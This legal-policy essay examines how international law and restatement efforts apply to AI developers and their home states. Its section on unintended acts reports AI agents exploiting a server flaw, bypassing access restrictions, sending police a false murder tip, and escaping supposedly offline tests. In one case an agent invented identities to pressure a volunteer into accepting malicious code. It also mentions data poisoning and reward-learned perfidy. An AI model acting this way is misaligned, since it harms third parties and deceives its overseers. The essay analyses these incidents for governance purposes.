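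| C (Territorial State) | Must investigate grave breaches and prosecute or hand over suspects. | Only the duties that every state has. |
| D | Only the duties that every state has. | Must act against the group once it knows of the attacks, if due diligence binds it in cyberspace. |

The sale to B is the easier half of the case, and attribution is simpler than it was for the convoy guards of 2007. Soldiers carry out the strikes, so the strikes are B's own acts whether or not B controlled the developer. If B's forces bomb a school because the model misidentified it as a barracks and they failed to check, B owes reparation. The developer has breached no international law, and C can do little to regulate a company that may have neither staff nor servers in C.

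A can refuse an export licence for the first model and, if the model runs on the developer's own servers, have the service cut off. In June 2026 the US government sent Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, an order covering access by foreign nationals. American Banker's *Anthropic shuts down Mythos 5, Fable 5 due to government order* reports that Anthropic responded by shutting down all access to two of its models. It is less clear that A must use these powers. The International Law Commission's articles make a state responsible if it aids another state's wrongful act and knows the circumstances. Renewing a licence after clear reports of unlawful strikes might meet that test, but failing to stop a private sale would probably not.

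The Home State category largely does not fit the second model. It assumes that a company keeps operating abroad while the state where it is registered oversees it. After publication the developer operates nothing. It has no contract with the group in D, cannot withdraw the weights, and may not know the group exists. If a company in a fifth country has retrained the model and removed its safeguards, it is unclear which state's company supplied it. There may also be no war, in which case the Home State's duties under humanitarian law do not apply.

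State A has the most power over the model before the weights are published, when there is no violation to prevent and no known victim. The existing duties mostly begin when a state knows, or ought to know, of a particular danger. By the time State A learns about the group in State D, it can share information and help trace the group, but it can no longer control the model. The Montreux Document dealt with private military companies, whose home states could at least still act after learning of misconduct, because a company needed its licence the following year.

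### Acts that nobody instructed

Developers now also supply AI agents, models that carry out tasks over many steps using tools such as a web browser. On 9 October 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) disclosed several unauthorised actions by Claude on real websites and servers. Claude had used a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form it should not have, and got around restrictions on data that required a fee or an access token. Some of the sites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic reported minimal real-world effects, briefed the White House and notified the agencies.

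Claude sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Anthropic had asked the model to invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the instructions ruled out logging in, creating accounts and making purchases but did not mention submitting forms. The site's filter marked the tip as spam, and it never reached detectives.

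This happened inside one country, so international law does not address it. If the site had belonged to the Canadian police, Canada would have a claim against the United States only if Claude's act were attributable to the United States. It would not be, because Anthropic exercises no governmental authority when it tests its own product, and no official instructed, directed or controlled the test. Anthropic did not instruct the false tip either, but that makes no difference to attribution.

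Canada's remaining argument would be that the United States failed in its duty of due diligence, which depends on what the United States knew. Claude sent the tip on 18 July, and Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police learned of it only when Anthropic told them in October. Developers can take even longer to notice an incident. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude broke into real systems during tests that were supposed to have no internet connection. One happened in January 2026, and the company did not find it until August. A government that does not require developers to report such incidents will usually not learn of them in time. But these disclosures make it harder for the United States to claim that it could not have foreseen the next incident, so its duty may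 become stricter with each report.

The result is different when a government runs the agent. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models for dangerous abilities, had its own incident in July 2026. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a hacking exercise in which the agents had open access to the internet. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. In the worst case, an agent tried to plant malicious code in a public software project and, though nobody had instructed it to deceive anyone, invented several identities to press a volunteer into approving the code. The volunteer refused, and the institute found no evidence of real-world harm.

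AISI is part of a British ministry, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (Dunton 2026, *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*). Under Article 4 of the International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility, the conduct of a state organ is the state's own, whoever or whatever carried it out. Under Article 7, this holds even if the organ exceeds its authority or ignores its instructions. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* and *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* both conclude that Article 4 covers a state's own autonomous systems, which seems right. If the volunteer had been in France, the attempt would in all likelihood have been Britain's act.

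Britain might still have broken no rule. France would most obviously invoke the Tallinn Manual's rule on sovereignty, but Britain rejects that rule. The agent did not try to coerce the French government and caused no damage.

A government that hires a contractor to run the agent falls between these two cases, and the law is least settled here. In the Nicaragua case, even choosing the contras' targets and planning their operations was not enough for effective control. A client does much the same with an agent when it pays, supplies the tools, names the target and lets the agent choose the steps. Applied literally, the effective control test would let a government escape responsibility by giving the agent a broad goal and not supervising it.

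Under the Commission's commentary, a state that gives lawful instructions to a private party does not normally assume the risk that the party will carry them out unlawfully, but a state with effective control remains responsible even when the party ignores particular instructions. A court could also reason that naming a target and a result is itself an instruction to take the steps that lead there. That would be a sensible reading, because a contractor's agent, unlike the contras, has no war of its own to fight. No international court seems to have decided such a case.

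*Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* notes that attribution settles responsibility only between states. A government can keep perfect internal records of who authorised an autonomous operation and never show them to its own parliament or public.

### What the law does not contain

General international law has no rule on when a developer may train a dangerous model, how the model must be tested, or what must be done if its operators lose control of it. Some regional and national law goes further. The EU's AI Act, for example, requires developers of the most capable models to evaluate them and report serious incidents, but it binds only developers that place models on the EU market.

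For each of the three gaps there is an older rule that comes close.

- **Training.** The weapons conventions prohibit acts and purposes. A model that could help make a pathogen is lawful if its developer has peaceful aims, however capable it is.
- **Testing.** Article 36 covers only what armed forces acquire or develop. In 2010, in a dispute between Argentina and Uruguay over pulp mills, the ICJ held that general international law may require an environmental impact assessment for an industrial project that could seriously harm a neighbour. It left the content of the assessment to national law.
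- **Loss of control.** The Corfu Channel judgment required Albania to warn ships about the mines. A state that knew an AI system was spreading out of control towards foreign networks would probably owe a similar warning. After the Chernobyl disaster, states wrote a convention on notifying one another of nuclear accidents, and nothing like it exists for AI.

Some lawyers think general duties already cover part of this area. Yang lists due diligence among the basic obligations of states that develop or use military AI. Druzin and colleagues go furthest and argue that states already have a legal duty to regulate AI because it might cause human extinction. They note that experts generally put the risk above zero but disagree on the figure. Under the precautionary principle, which they regard as a general principle of international law, scientific uncertainty is no reason to postpone measures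 against irreversible harm. They argue that this principle and the right to life, which obliges states to protect people from threats, would together require governments to act now.

The argument is weakest where it relies on the precautionary principle. Druzin and colleagues acknowledge that lawyers still debate the principle's exact legal contours, and in the pulp mills case the ICJ said only that a precautionary approach "may be relevant" to interpreting the treaty in dispute. The second weakness is that they derive a duty to regulate without indicating which models to stop or what tests to require, so two governments with opposite policies could both claim to comply. They themselves write that no legal framework for this threat currently exists.

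Others read the climate opinion as a reason for caution. According to an article on Verfassungsblog, a legal debate site, the ICJ said that due diligence "does not exist independently" and is only the standard for carrying out another obligation. McGill University's *With Due Diligence* reports that the Court connected it to the customary duty to prevent significant harm to the environment. On this reading, a claim against a developer's home state would need a separate duty to prevent harm from AI as such, and there is little evidence that states accept one.

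*Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) finds too little theory and too few institutions to deal with responsibility and compensation for cross-border AI harm. The paper considers models such as liability without fault and shared compensation funds, which nuclear power and other dangerous industries already use. States created most such international schemes by treaty, which suggests that general duties were not enough for those industries either.

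The sceptics have the better argument about current law, except where a government already knows of a specific and serious danger. If officials in A have test results showing that an unreleased model gives real help with making a nerve agent, and they let the developer publish it, the chemical weapons treaty, Resolution 1540 and the duty to prevent harm all give other states grounds for complaint. If A never asks for the test results, other states will find it much harder to show that A has broken any rule.

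## Who is restating the law for AI now, and do those texts reach the developers?

Most texts on AI and international law in progress in 2026 concern armed forces, where states already agree that existing law applies. AI developers take part in the work mainly as suppliers and technical advisers. A few texts address companies directly, but they recommend conduct without claiming that international law already requires it.

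### The Lieber Manual

The closest successor to the Tallinn Manuals is the Lieber Institute's *Lieber Manual on International Law Applicable to Artificial Intelligence in Warfare*, an expert manual that its partners have also called the West Point Manual. Michael Schmitt, who led both Tallinn projects, directs it with Sean Watts, and Klaudia Klonowska is the managing director. *Law Formation and Development*, a set of lecture slides by Schmitt, lists eight earlier expert manuals, published between 1995 and 2023, on subjects from naval warfare to peace operations.

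Drafting began on 15 January 2025. Partner institutions have since hosted workshops on separate areas of law, including naval warfare, cyber operations, state responsibility, and chemical, biological and nuclear materials. Several partners, such as the Naval War College and the Army Cyber Institute, belong to the US armed forces. Only one announced partner, the National University of Singapore, is outside NATO countries, so the project may face the same criticism of its membership as the Tallinn groups did.

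AI companies have supplied information. On 15 May 2025 the Strauss Center at the University of Texas, one of the project's partners, held a workshop with AI firms, which the institute does not name. According to his Lawfare contributor profile, Scott Sullivan, one of the drafters, is a West Point law professor and the project's primary technology adviser.

Watts explained the review process at a workshop in Singapore in April 2026. Subject specialists and editors check the drafts, a "red team" challenges them, and the directors will later consult international experts and states. He said the manual should include a broad range of reasonable legal views and is not meant to create law. The drafters rely on the sources in Article 38 of the ICJ's statute, as a restatement should. The institute expects the work to continue into 2027, and its Singapore partner expects publication in 2028, according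 to NUS CIL's *CIL Contributes to New West Point Manual on International Law*.

The manual is intended for commanders, legal advisers and "other relevant stakeholders". It will cover humanitarian law, human rights law and state responsibility, which impose duties on states and individuals. It will therefore probably treat a developer as a private party whose conduct may be attributable to a state, or whose servers may become a target. The chapter on state responsibility could matter most to developers. Columbia Law School hosted a workshop on that subject in April 2026, and the drafters may have to take a position on whether a government is responsible for an AI agent that its contractor runs.

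### What the Singapore workshop left open

The Centre for International Law (CIL) at the National University of Singapore hosted the meeting on 16 and 17 April. Its report, *AI Manual Workshop*, describes several disagreements that the drafters will have to settle or record.

One question was whether existing law is enough. Zhixiong Huang argued for a new treaty because he thinks current law leaves gaps in accountability and provides too little legal certainty. Pisal Chanty thought humanitarian law already provides a sufficient basis for regulating decision-support systems, software that helps officers analyse intelligence or choose targets. Paul Lie, a lawyer at Singapore's defence ministry who spoke in a personal capacity, thought lawyers know which law applies but struggle to apply it. If Huang is right, a manual that keeps to existing law can describe the gaps but cannot close them.

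Speakers also disagreed about the "responsibility gap", the worry that nobody may be answerable when people and machines share a decision. Mun-eon Park said that a person who foresees unlawful harm and goes ahead may still have the intent needed for a crime, but that prosecutors will find intent much harder to prove when the system influences the decision. He suggested insurance and compensation schemes for victims. Drexx Laggui described a fictional case in which an autonomous weapon kills civilians within milliseconds because of an algorithmic error. He argued that investigators could still trace responsibility through procurement, testing and command decisions if they examined the system's training data, logs and override mechanisms. The developer would often hold much of that evidence.

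A third disagreement concerned data. On the traditional reading, the ban on attacking civilian objects covers only tangible things. Thanapat Chatinakrob argued that data should have the same protection when it serves the function of physical infrastructure, because an attacker can disable a hospital by disrupting its data alone. Samuel White discussed data poisoning, in which someone alters training data so that a military system misidentifies its targets. He found that the rules on sovereignty, intervention and force give only partial guidance on data poisoning in peacetime. Clearer rules on either point would mostly protect developers from hostile states, since developers hold the data that an attacker would want to alter.

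Other speakers came closer to what developers do. Jonathan Kwik, a member of the drafting team, argued that legal scrutiny should start with design, training and testing, because these stages shape a system's behaviour long before anyone uses it. Dora Velenczei gave an example involving perfidy, the war crime of killing or wounding an enemy by falsely claiming legal protection, for instance by pretending to surrender. She warned that a system trained by trial and error to win could discover such a trick without anyone programming it. Her proposed review has four steps:

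1. Assess which signals the system can send.
2. Examine what its training rewards.
3. Have testers try to provoke the behaviour.
4. Require human oversight wherever the system deals with protected signs, such as medical symbols.

A supplier would often have to do much of the work in the second and third steps. But the duty to review weapons belongs to the state, so a manual that adopted Velenczei's proposal could only guide the questions an army asks its supplier.

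That limit matters most to countries that import their AI systems. Colonel Bagus Jatmiko said many Southeast Asian states lack the technical ability to audit the systems they buy, and he called for regional testing and binding rules. Participants also wanted the manual to include state practice from the region so that it would be relevant and legitimate there.

### Red Cross advice to technology companies

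The ICRC addresses companies more directly. The Record's *Red Cross says tech companies should protect civilians during conflicts* summarises the ICRC's October 2023 advice. The advice is that technology companies should monitor how their products are used in war, and prevent or minimise military use of their civilian services. They should physically or technically separate the data and communications infrastructure they provide to armed forces from what they provide to civilians, and tell employees about the risks and possible legal consequences of military work. When companies go beyond their legal obligations, they should avoid disrupting health care and humanitarian aid.

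Part of this advice rests on existing rules about when companies and their staff lose protection from attack, but no treaty requires a cloud company to keep its military customers on separate servers. The ICRC's guidance on company infrastructure and staff reflects this difference. It describes loss of protection as a rule of humanitarian law, but only "encourages" companies to assess how parties to a conflict might use their services. It also says companies "should" avoid contributing to violations.

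Individual employees, unlike their companies, have duties under humanitarian law. *From hackers to tech companies* (Rodenhäuser, D'Cunha and colleagues, 2025), a post on the ICRC's law blog, sets out five risks to civilians who become involved in digital operations in war, along with the obligations of civilians and states.

AI may increase the risks to company staff. *The military AI industry's involvement in armed conflict* (2026), a backgrounder from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), expects that suppliers will have to constantly monitor, update and refine many military AI products while armies use them. That work could bring more of their staff close to taking a direct part in hostilities. The backgrounder adds that many suppliers are new to the defence market and are encountering humanitarian law for the first time.

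The ICRC has tried to reach such companies in person. At an AI industry event in June 2025, its legal adviser Jonathan Horowitz told The National (2025) that existing constraints still apply to new technology and that the ICRC wanted to remind people there of the rules. A year later it published *Frequently asked questions* (2026), a general explanation that covers autonomous weapons, decision-support systems and cyber operations.

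Governments are also working with the ICRC on a text about digital operations in war, through a process like the one behind the Montreux Document. Ghana, Luxembourg, Mexico and Switzerland chair the work, which runs from 2025 to 2026 and is open to all states, according to the RCRC Conference, the periodic meeting of governments and the Red Cross and Red Crescent movement. The ICRC's *Preventing ICT Threats to Civilian Populations in Times of Armed Conflict* (2026) described the guidance in July as forthcoming and based on consultations with more than 100 states and other participants. The guidance is meant to help states and warring parties carry out their existing duties. The resolution behind the process merely encourages Red Cross and Red Crescent bodies to pursue dialogue with technology companies.

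Governments that want companies to build military AI that is "lawful by design" first have to work out what that means for a supplier. Bruun and Goussac (2026), in *Collaboration without over-reliance*, call this an open question. They support considering the law at the design stage, but warn that states may rely too heavily on industry to do so. A supplier can make a system easier to use lawfully, but it cannot judge in advance whether a particular attack would harm too many civilians, so the army has to judge that when it attacks.

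### Summits on responsible military AI

The Netherlands held the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in The Hague in 2023. South Korea hosted the second in Seoul in 2024, and about 60 states, including the United States, supported its closing text. The third took place in A Coruña, Spain, on 4 and 5 February 2026. The summits bring together governments, companies, academics and civil society, as HCSS's *GC REAIM at the REAIM 2026 Summit* (2026) explains.

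Support fell sharply in A Coruña, where, according to Ermert (2026) in *Artificial Intelligence*, 35 of the 80 states represented signed the final recommendations. Germany signed, but the United States and China did not. The signatories recommended that national policy comply with international law, that armed forces assess a system's risks before using it, and that they document decisions so that someone remains accountable for them.

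Only the first of these points restates the law. The others resemble the good practices in Part Two of the Montreux Document, but the text has no counterpart to Part One explaining which legal duty each practice serves. A government can learn from the text what careful states do, but not what it would owe another state if it acted differently.

The summit process also includes a commission, GC REAIM, which the Dutch foreign ministry launched in 2023 with the Hague Centre for Strategic Studies as its secretariat. South Korea presented the commission's report, *Responsible by Design* (2025), at the UN Security Council that September. Its guidelines are for industry as well as for states and armed forces. In A Coruña, UN representatives gave the go-ahead for a catalogue of voluntary measures for companies that supply military AI, which would address at least some developers by function.

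### UN talks on military AI

The UN General Assembly decided in December 2025 to hold its first exchanges on military AI beyond autonomous weapons. The vote was 167 in favour and five against (Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States), according to *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026). The exchanges followed a report in which the Secretary-General summarised the views of 31 states and 18 other contributors. One of the eleven priorities that states named for later talks was national regulation to ensure that the private sector complies with international law.

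Little of that interest in companies remained when the talks took place in Geneva from 15 to 17 June 2026. Joris, Siatitsa and Falchetta, who work for civil society groups that took part, report in *Human rights in the shadow of military exceptionalism* (2026) that the official discussion focused almost entirely on states, and that most of the big technology companies supplying armed forces did not actively take part. Across thirteen sessions, the organisers gave only one hour to proposals for rules. Companies were free to attend, so their absence was at least partly their own choice.

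The United States stayed away from the UN talks on military AI, and Russia strongly opposed any binding measures, according to Klare (2026) in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*. Participants considered options from a binding ban on AI in targeting to voluntary pledges, but agreed on little except that more talks would be useful. They left the next step to the General Assembly. In *AI in the Military Domain* (2026), GCSP sees a chance to merge the scattered initiatives into one forum, but expects the great powers' reluctance to make that difficult.

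Talks on autonomous weapons are older and more advanced. States hold them under a 1980 convention on certain conventional weapons, whose parties decide by consensus. Most states support "context-appropriate human control and judgment" over these weapons, a phrase in the draft text, but there is no agreement on whether it restates existing law or describes good practice. Austria, Pakistan and the ICRC consider it an implicit requirement of humanitarian law, while the United States regards it as useful guidance on how to comply.

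Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that opposition from the United States, Russia and others blocked a mandate to negotiate a treaty at the convention's review conference in November 2026, although campaigners counted 98 states that supported or were open to a binding text. The parties instead gave their group of experts two more years to draft an instrument and postponed the decision on whether it would be binding. Russia resisted a treaty by arguing that existing humanitarian law already governs these weapons, which is also the premise of a restatement.

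Developers are more present in the UN's informal work. The UN Institute for Disarmament Research runs a roundtable on AI, security and ethics that it set up with Microsoft, according to Digital Watch's *WS #123 Responsible AI in Security Governance Risks and Innovation*. The Lieber project gave its first official presentation at the roundtable's conference in March 2025. The roundtable gives companies a chance to influence the discussion but places no duties on them.

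### Human rights guidance for AI companies

Civilian texts are addressed mainly to companies. Since 2019, the UN human rights office's B-Tech project has applied the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights to technology companies. In 2023 it published papers on generative AI. The project asks developers to apply the principles' due diligence process to their models. In 2025 the UN's expert group on business and human rights published a report on buying and deploying AI, mainly for the governments and companies that use it.

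The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, has its own guidelines for multinational companies, which are aligned with the UN principles. Governments extended them in 2023 to cover harm linked to a company's technology. The OECD has since written due diligence guidance for AI, based on its usual six steps, from adopting a policy to helping to remedy harm. The guidelines do not bind companies, but each government that adheres to them must set up a national contact point to hear complaints. A contact point can mediate and publish its findings, but it cannot award damages.

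Neither set of guidance restates companies' legal duties. People who apply it to military AI are sometimes unclear about this. Joris and colleagues write that the Guiding Principles affirm that companies "must respect international humanitarian law", but the commentary on the principles uses the word "should". Privacy International's *Statement for Informal Exchanges on Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) relies on the principles to ask companies to stop supplying AI for the use of force until states agree on rules. The principles ask companies to find and prevent harm, but they do not prohibit a whole class of products.

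Privacy International also asked that licences and acceptable-use policies for military customers include binding data-protection terms. This demand is more practical, since a developer can enforce terms it writes into a contract. The developer would be setting conditions for its customer, the reverse of the Montreux good practices, under which the customer sets conditions for the company.

### The texts side by side

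| Text | Author | Addressee | Subject | Legal claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lieber Manual (2027 or 2028) | Experts led from West Point | Commanders and their lawyers | AI in warfare | Restates existing law |
| Advice to technology companies (2023) | ICRC | Companies, as well as states and others | Digital services in war | States the law on loss of protection and recommends the rest |
| Guidance on digital operations (forthcoming in July 2026) | States and the ICRC | States and warring parties | Digital operations in war | Explains how to carry out existing duties |
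| A Coruña recommendations (2026) | 35 states | Governments and armed forces | Military AI | Political commitments |
| *Responsible by Design* (2025) | Commission launched by the Netherlands | Governments, armed forces and industry | Military AI | Recommendations |
| Instrument on autonomous weapons (due by 2028) | Government experts | States | Autonomous weapons | Undecided |
| B-Tech papers (from 2019) | UN human rights office | Companies and states | Harm to people from technology | Applies the UN Guiding Principles, which do not bind companies |
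| AI due diligence guidance | OECD | Companies | Harm from AI systems | Recommendations, with a complaints route |

None of these texts claims that international law binds developers directly, which is consistent with the law. The military texts mostly address the state that buys or uses a system, the equivalent of Montreux's Contracting State. The greater omission is that they leave aside what a developer's home state owes other countries when the developer trains a dangerous model for peaceful purposes or publishes its weights. Several existing duties bear on that question, but none of these texts brings them together.

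The restatements also leave AI agents that act across borders in peacetime largely uncovered. An agent that breaks into a foreign company's network during a test is not taking part in warfare, the Lieber Manual's main subject. The third Tallinn Manual may cover states' duties concerning private hackers, and its rules could extend to such an agent, but the people who run the agent would still have no text written for them.

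Bruun and colleagues describe a clear separation between the UN's work on military and civilian AI, which adds to the problem. The General Assembly has confined its new scientific panel of 40 experts and its Global Dialogue on AI Governance to non-military uses, and the panel's reports will not prescribe policy. A developer may sell the same model to hospitals and armies, but diplomats discuss those uses in separate meetings. The human rights guidance does ask home states to regulate companies and provide remedies for people who are harmed, but it does not cover what a home state owes another state when a model developed on its territory causes damage abroad.

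## Would a restatement suit AI developers?

Nobody has written an equivalent of the Montreux Document for AI developers. Whether one would work depends largely on whether the AI industry has the conditions that helped the original.

### The two industries compared

| Condition | Security companies around 2008 | AI developers in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Settled law | Plenty, in the Geneva Conventions and the rules on state responsibility | Plenty on military use and weapons of mass destruction, little on training, testing and release |
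| State clients | Three governments accounted for about 85% of demand | Governments are a few customers among many |
| Licensing | States could refuse to renew a company's licence | States can control exports and hosted services, but cannot recall published weights |
| Visible harm | Guards shot people in public | A strike based on a faulty model looks like any other bad strike, and the public learns of many incidents from the developers |
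| Number of firms | Hundreds | About twenty signed the main international commitments |
| Industry's interest | Companies wanted to shed the mercenary label | Developers already have customers and investors, and mainly want to influence regulation |
| Major states | The United States, Britain and China joined, but Russia did not | The United States and China rarely sign the same text |

A restatement would be easiest to draft for armies that buy AI models, which the Lieber Manual already covers. The duties of a developer's home state would add only a few paragraphs, because the law on training and testing has gaps. The Montreux drafters had far more treaty text to work from and could leave most of the hard questions to that document's good practices.

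The small number of AI developers is an advantage. Of the hundreds of security companies that signed their industry's code of conduct, only a minority accepted supervision. An association for twenty AI developers would cost less to run, and a large developer's absence would be obvious. But governments also have fewer AI suppliers to choose from, so they may hesitate to exclude a developer whose model they need.

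AI developers would probably welcome a restatement, since nearly all the duties in it would fall on states. *The Role of Private Actors in Military AI Governance* (Ganeeva, 2026) reports that Microsoft, for example, has argued for flexible cooperation among "smaller groups of like-minded states" rather than formal treaties. But developers need the text less than security companies did, because they don't have to convince customers such as banks and hospitals that they aren't mercenaries.

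The attitude of the major powers is a greater obstacle. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025) recounts that China signed the declaration of the first AI safety summit, at Bletchley in Britain in 2023, but declined to sign the next one in Seoul. China signed again in Paris in 2025, where the United States and Britain refused. Neither the United States nor China signed the 2026 recommendations on military AI. A restatement requires less of governments than these declarations do, because it purports to add nothing to their duties. But the United States already disputes the duties that matter most for a developer's home state, such as due diligence in cyberspace.

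Downloadable models have no parallel in the security industry. The good practices in the Montreux Document rely on clients and home states having some control over a company and its guards, but nobody has that control over weights that anyone can download. Even if every large developer followed a code of conduct perfectly, the code would not apply to strangers who retrain a published model. Any advice would therefore have to concentrate on the decision to publish, which is where there is the least binding law.

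Models that run on the developer's own servers are different because the developer can often see how customers use them and can cut off access within minutes. No home state could do this with a team of guards in Baghdad. A restatement for AI developers would have to treat these two kinds of product separately, although the same company may sell both.

### Microsoft's Digital Geneva Convention

Technology companies and governments have borrowed from the Montreux method before. In February 2017 Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, called for a Digital Geneva Convention, in which governments would promise to protect civilians from state cyberattacks in peacetime. He also wanted an independent organisation to investigate attacks and publish evidence of which state was responsible.

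Smith's models for that organisation were the International Atomic Energy Agency and the Red Cross. An analysis by DiploFoundation, which trains diplomats, suggested a third model, made up of the Montreux Document, the security companies' code of conduct and their association, ICoCA.

The comparison works only in part. ICoCA supervises firms that chose to join because certification helps them win contracts. Smith's organisation would have accused governments, which had no similar reason to cooperate. His convention also differed from a restatement because it was meant to turn voluntary norms for cyberspace into legal obligations, on the premise that existing law was insufficient.

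Governments did not take up Microsoft's proposed convention, a treaty that would have bound states. The main results were a promise by companies and a political declaration. In April 2018, 34 companies, including Microsoft and Facebook, signed the Cybersecurity Tech Accord, promising among other things not to help governments attack innocent citizens and enterprises. Digital Watch's *Industry cyber norms* reports that 45 companies had signed by that June, but not Apple, Amazon or Google. In November 2018 President Macron launched the Paris Call, a declaration of nine principles for governments and companies. The United States, Russia and China did not back it at launch, although the United States joined in 2021.

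### The Pall Mall Process

France and Britain came closer to the Montreux pattern in February 2024, when they launched the Pall Mall Process on commercial hacking tools. It covers companies that sell spyware, information about software flaws, and hacking services. As with security companies, governments wrote a text for states before turning to one for industry.

Supporters of the Pall Mall Process adopted its code of practice for states in Paris in April 2025. In the preface, reproduced in the UK government's *The Pall Mall Process Code of Practice for States* (2025), they describe the code as "voluntary and non-binding". According to the French Foreign Ministry's *Pall Mall Process* (2025), 45 states and international organisations attended the conference, but AFCEA's *Regulating Commercial Cyber Intrusion Capabilities* reports that only 21 states signed at the launch.

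*Can the Pall Mall Process Curb Spyware Abuse?* (Panagiotopoulos, 2026) reports 27 signatories by July 2026. British intelligence estimates that about 100 countries have bought such tools. Israel and India, where important suppliers are based, have stayed out. SecurityBrief Asia noted that the United States did not sign at first, but the Cybersecurity Tech Accord's *International Cybersecurity Thermometer inches higher in 2026* (2026) now lists it as a signatory.

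The code for states has no equivalent of Part One of the Montreux Document. It contains political commitments and recommendations, and it mentions international law as one measure of responsible use. Fionnuala Ní Aoláin, a former UN special rapporteur on human rights and counter-terrorism, told Panagiotopoulos that the code does not set out states' obligations specifically enough. Alexandra Paulus of the German research institute SWP made a similar point about the standards for responsible use, whose practical meaning governments still dispute. A short restatement of human rights law on surveillance would have answered at least part of this criticism, if the governments could have agreed on one.

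Ní Aoláin also thinks the process moves governments from denying that they use spyware to embracing it. Critics made the same charge about the Montreux Document and private security companies. The criticism is stronger here because the Montreux Document at least listed binding duties alongside its advice on hiring. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law points out that the Pall Mall code does not prohibit governments from buying high-risk spyware.

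So far there is little sign that the code has changed conduct. The Cybersecurity Tech Accord found hardly any evidence that signatories had altered how they handle hacking tools, and it reported that spyware companies or their infrastructure were still present in seven of them, including the United States, France and Germany. These findings need some caution because the companies behind the Accord are not neutral, since spyware vendors break into their products. A vendor's presence also does not breach the code, and the study came only about a year after the code was adopted. Paulus, who is more sympathetic to the process, says that drafting the code started new debates inside governments, but expects few political consequences without an accountability mechanism.

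The organisers planned to finish the code for industry at the Paris Peace Forum in November 2026. Their consultation drew 68 responses, 27 of them from companies. Respondents stressed vetting customers, checking suppliers and being open about who owns a company, which firms in the market do unevenly. Paulus told The Record that a good text could guide public procurement, company compliance offices and export controls. In the security industry, procurement rules affected companies more than the Document itself did.

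The organisers also have to decide which companies to admit. Sources told The Record that NSO Group, the Israeli maker of the Pegasus spyware, had begun to engage with the process. Diplomats later told Panagiotopoulos that companies under sanctions would not be consulted. The organisers of a code for AI developers would face a milder version of the same problem, since a developer with a poor record would gain the most from a certificate.

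### How AI companies keep their promises

AI companies have made several sets of non-binding promises, and researchers have tried to score them. The Biden White House obtained the first large set, eight commitments from seven companies, in July 2023. Nine more companies had joined by July 2024.

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) broke the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for public evidence, up to the end of 2024, that each of the 16 companies met them. Two researchers independently scored all 480 company-indicator pairs. They agreed on 76%, and the whole team settled the rest.

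The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83% and Apple last with 13%, though Apple had joined only five months before the cut-off. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, averaged 74%, and the other ten companies 41%.

Companies did worst on protecting their model weights from theft, and eleven of the sixteen scored zero. Wang and colleagues give the average for this commitment as 17% in their abstract and 22.9% in their results. Only the lower figure fits their data, because none of the other five companies met all three indicators, so the average cannot exceed 21%. The best average, 92% for labelling AI-generated sound and images, is inflated because companies that make no such models scored full marks by default. The eight companies that do make them averaged 84%.

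A zero in this study means that the researchers found no public proof that a company kept a commitment, which doesn't show that the company broke it. Only one of the eight commitments required public reporting, and companies have good reasons not to publish details of their security. Wang and colleagues also could not know what the companies would have done without the commitments. They suspect that the earliest signatories, which scored higher, already had business practices that fitted the commitments.

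Governments obtained a second set of promises from companies around the Seoul summit in May 2024. The companies agreed to publish safety frameworks, which are policies for managing severe risks, and to define thresholds for those risks. In extreme cases they would "not … develop or deploy a model or system at all". According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), eight of the twenty signatories had not published a framework, including all three Chinese signatories that it names, MiniMax, Zhipu and 01.AI. This is the clearest evidence of broken promises because publication is easy to check.

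*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the twelve published frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic. A company that adopted its peers' best practice on every criterion would score 54%.

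Stelling and colleagues scored the frameworks' contents against a standard that the companies never accepted, and did not examine whether companies follow their frameworks. Their findings about wording matter more here. Most companies use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for decisions as serious as pausing development. All twelve scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate, and some had weakened earlier commitments without a clear explanation. With wording this loose, an outsider often cannot tell whether a company has kept its promise.

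The G7 countries' Hiroshima code of conduct, from October 2023, lists eleven actions for organisations that develop advanced AI. Companies had signed the White House commitments individually, but they did not do so with the code. In February 2025 the OECD opened a system for companies to publish answers to a common questionnaire about the code, and 20 organisations took part in the first round. The OECD does not verify the answers, so they show only which companies are willing to report and what they choose to disclose.

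### What these scores mean for a restatement

All three sets of promises differ from a restatement of binding duties because a company that ignores a promise usually breaks no law. The Hiroshima code reflects this difference by saying that states "must" abide by their human rights obligations, while companies' activities "should" be in line with the UN Guiding Principles. Low scores for companies therefore don't predict how governments would treat a list of their existing duties.

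But a restatement for AI would contain hardly any duties for developers. It would need a companion code to influence them, like the one security companies signed two years after Montreux, and that code would be another voluntary promise. The evidence on such promises suggests that large, visible companies would do a good part of what they signed, that smaller ones would do much less, and that nobody could verify the most sensitive commitments from public documents. Certification by outside auditors, which the security industry has and the White House commitments lacked, would help with verification.

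The studies are also relevant to drafting the text. Wang and colleagues blame vague wording for much of the disagreement between their scorers, and recommend stating what evidence would show that a company has met a commitment. The Montreux Document is similarly vague where it requires states to act "within their power".

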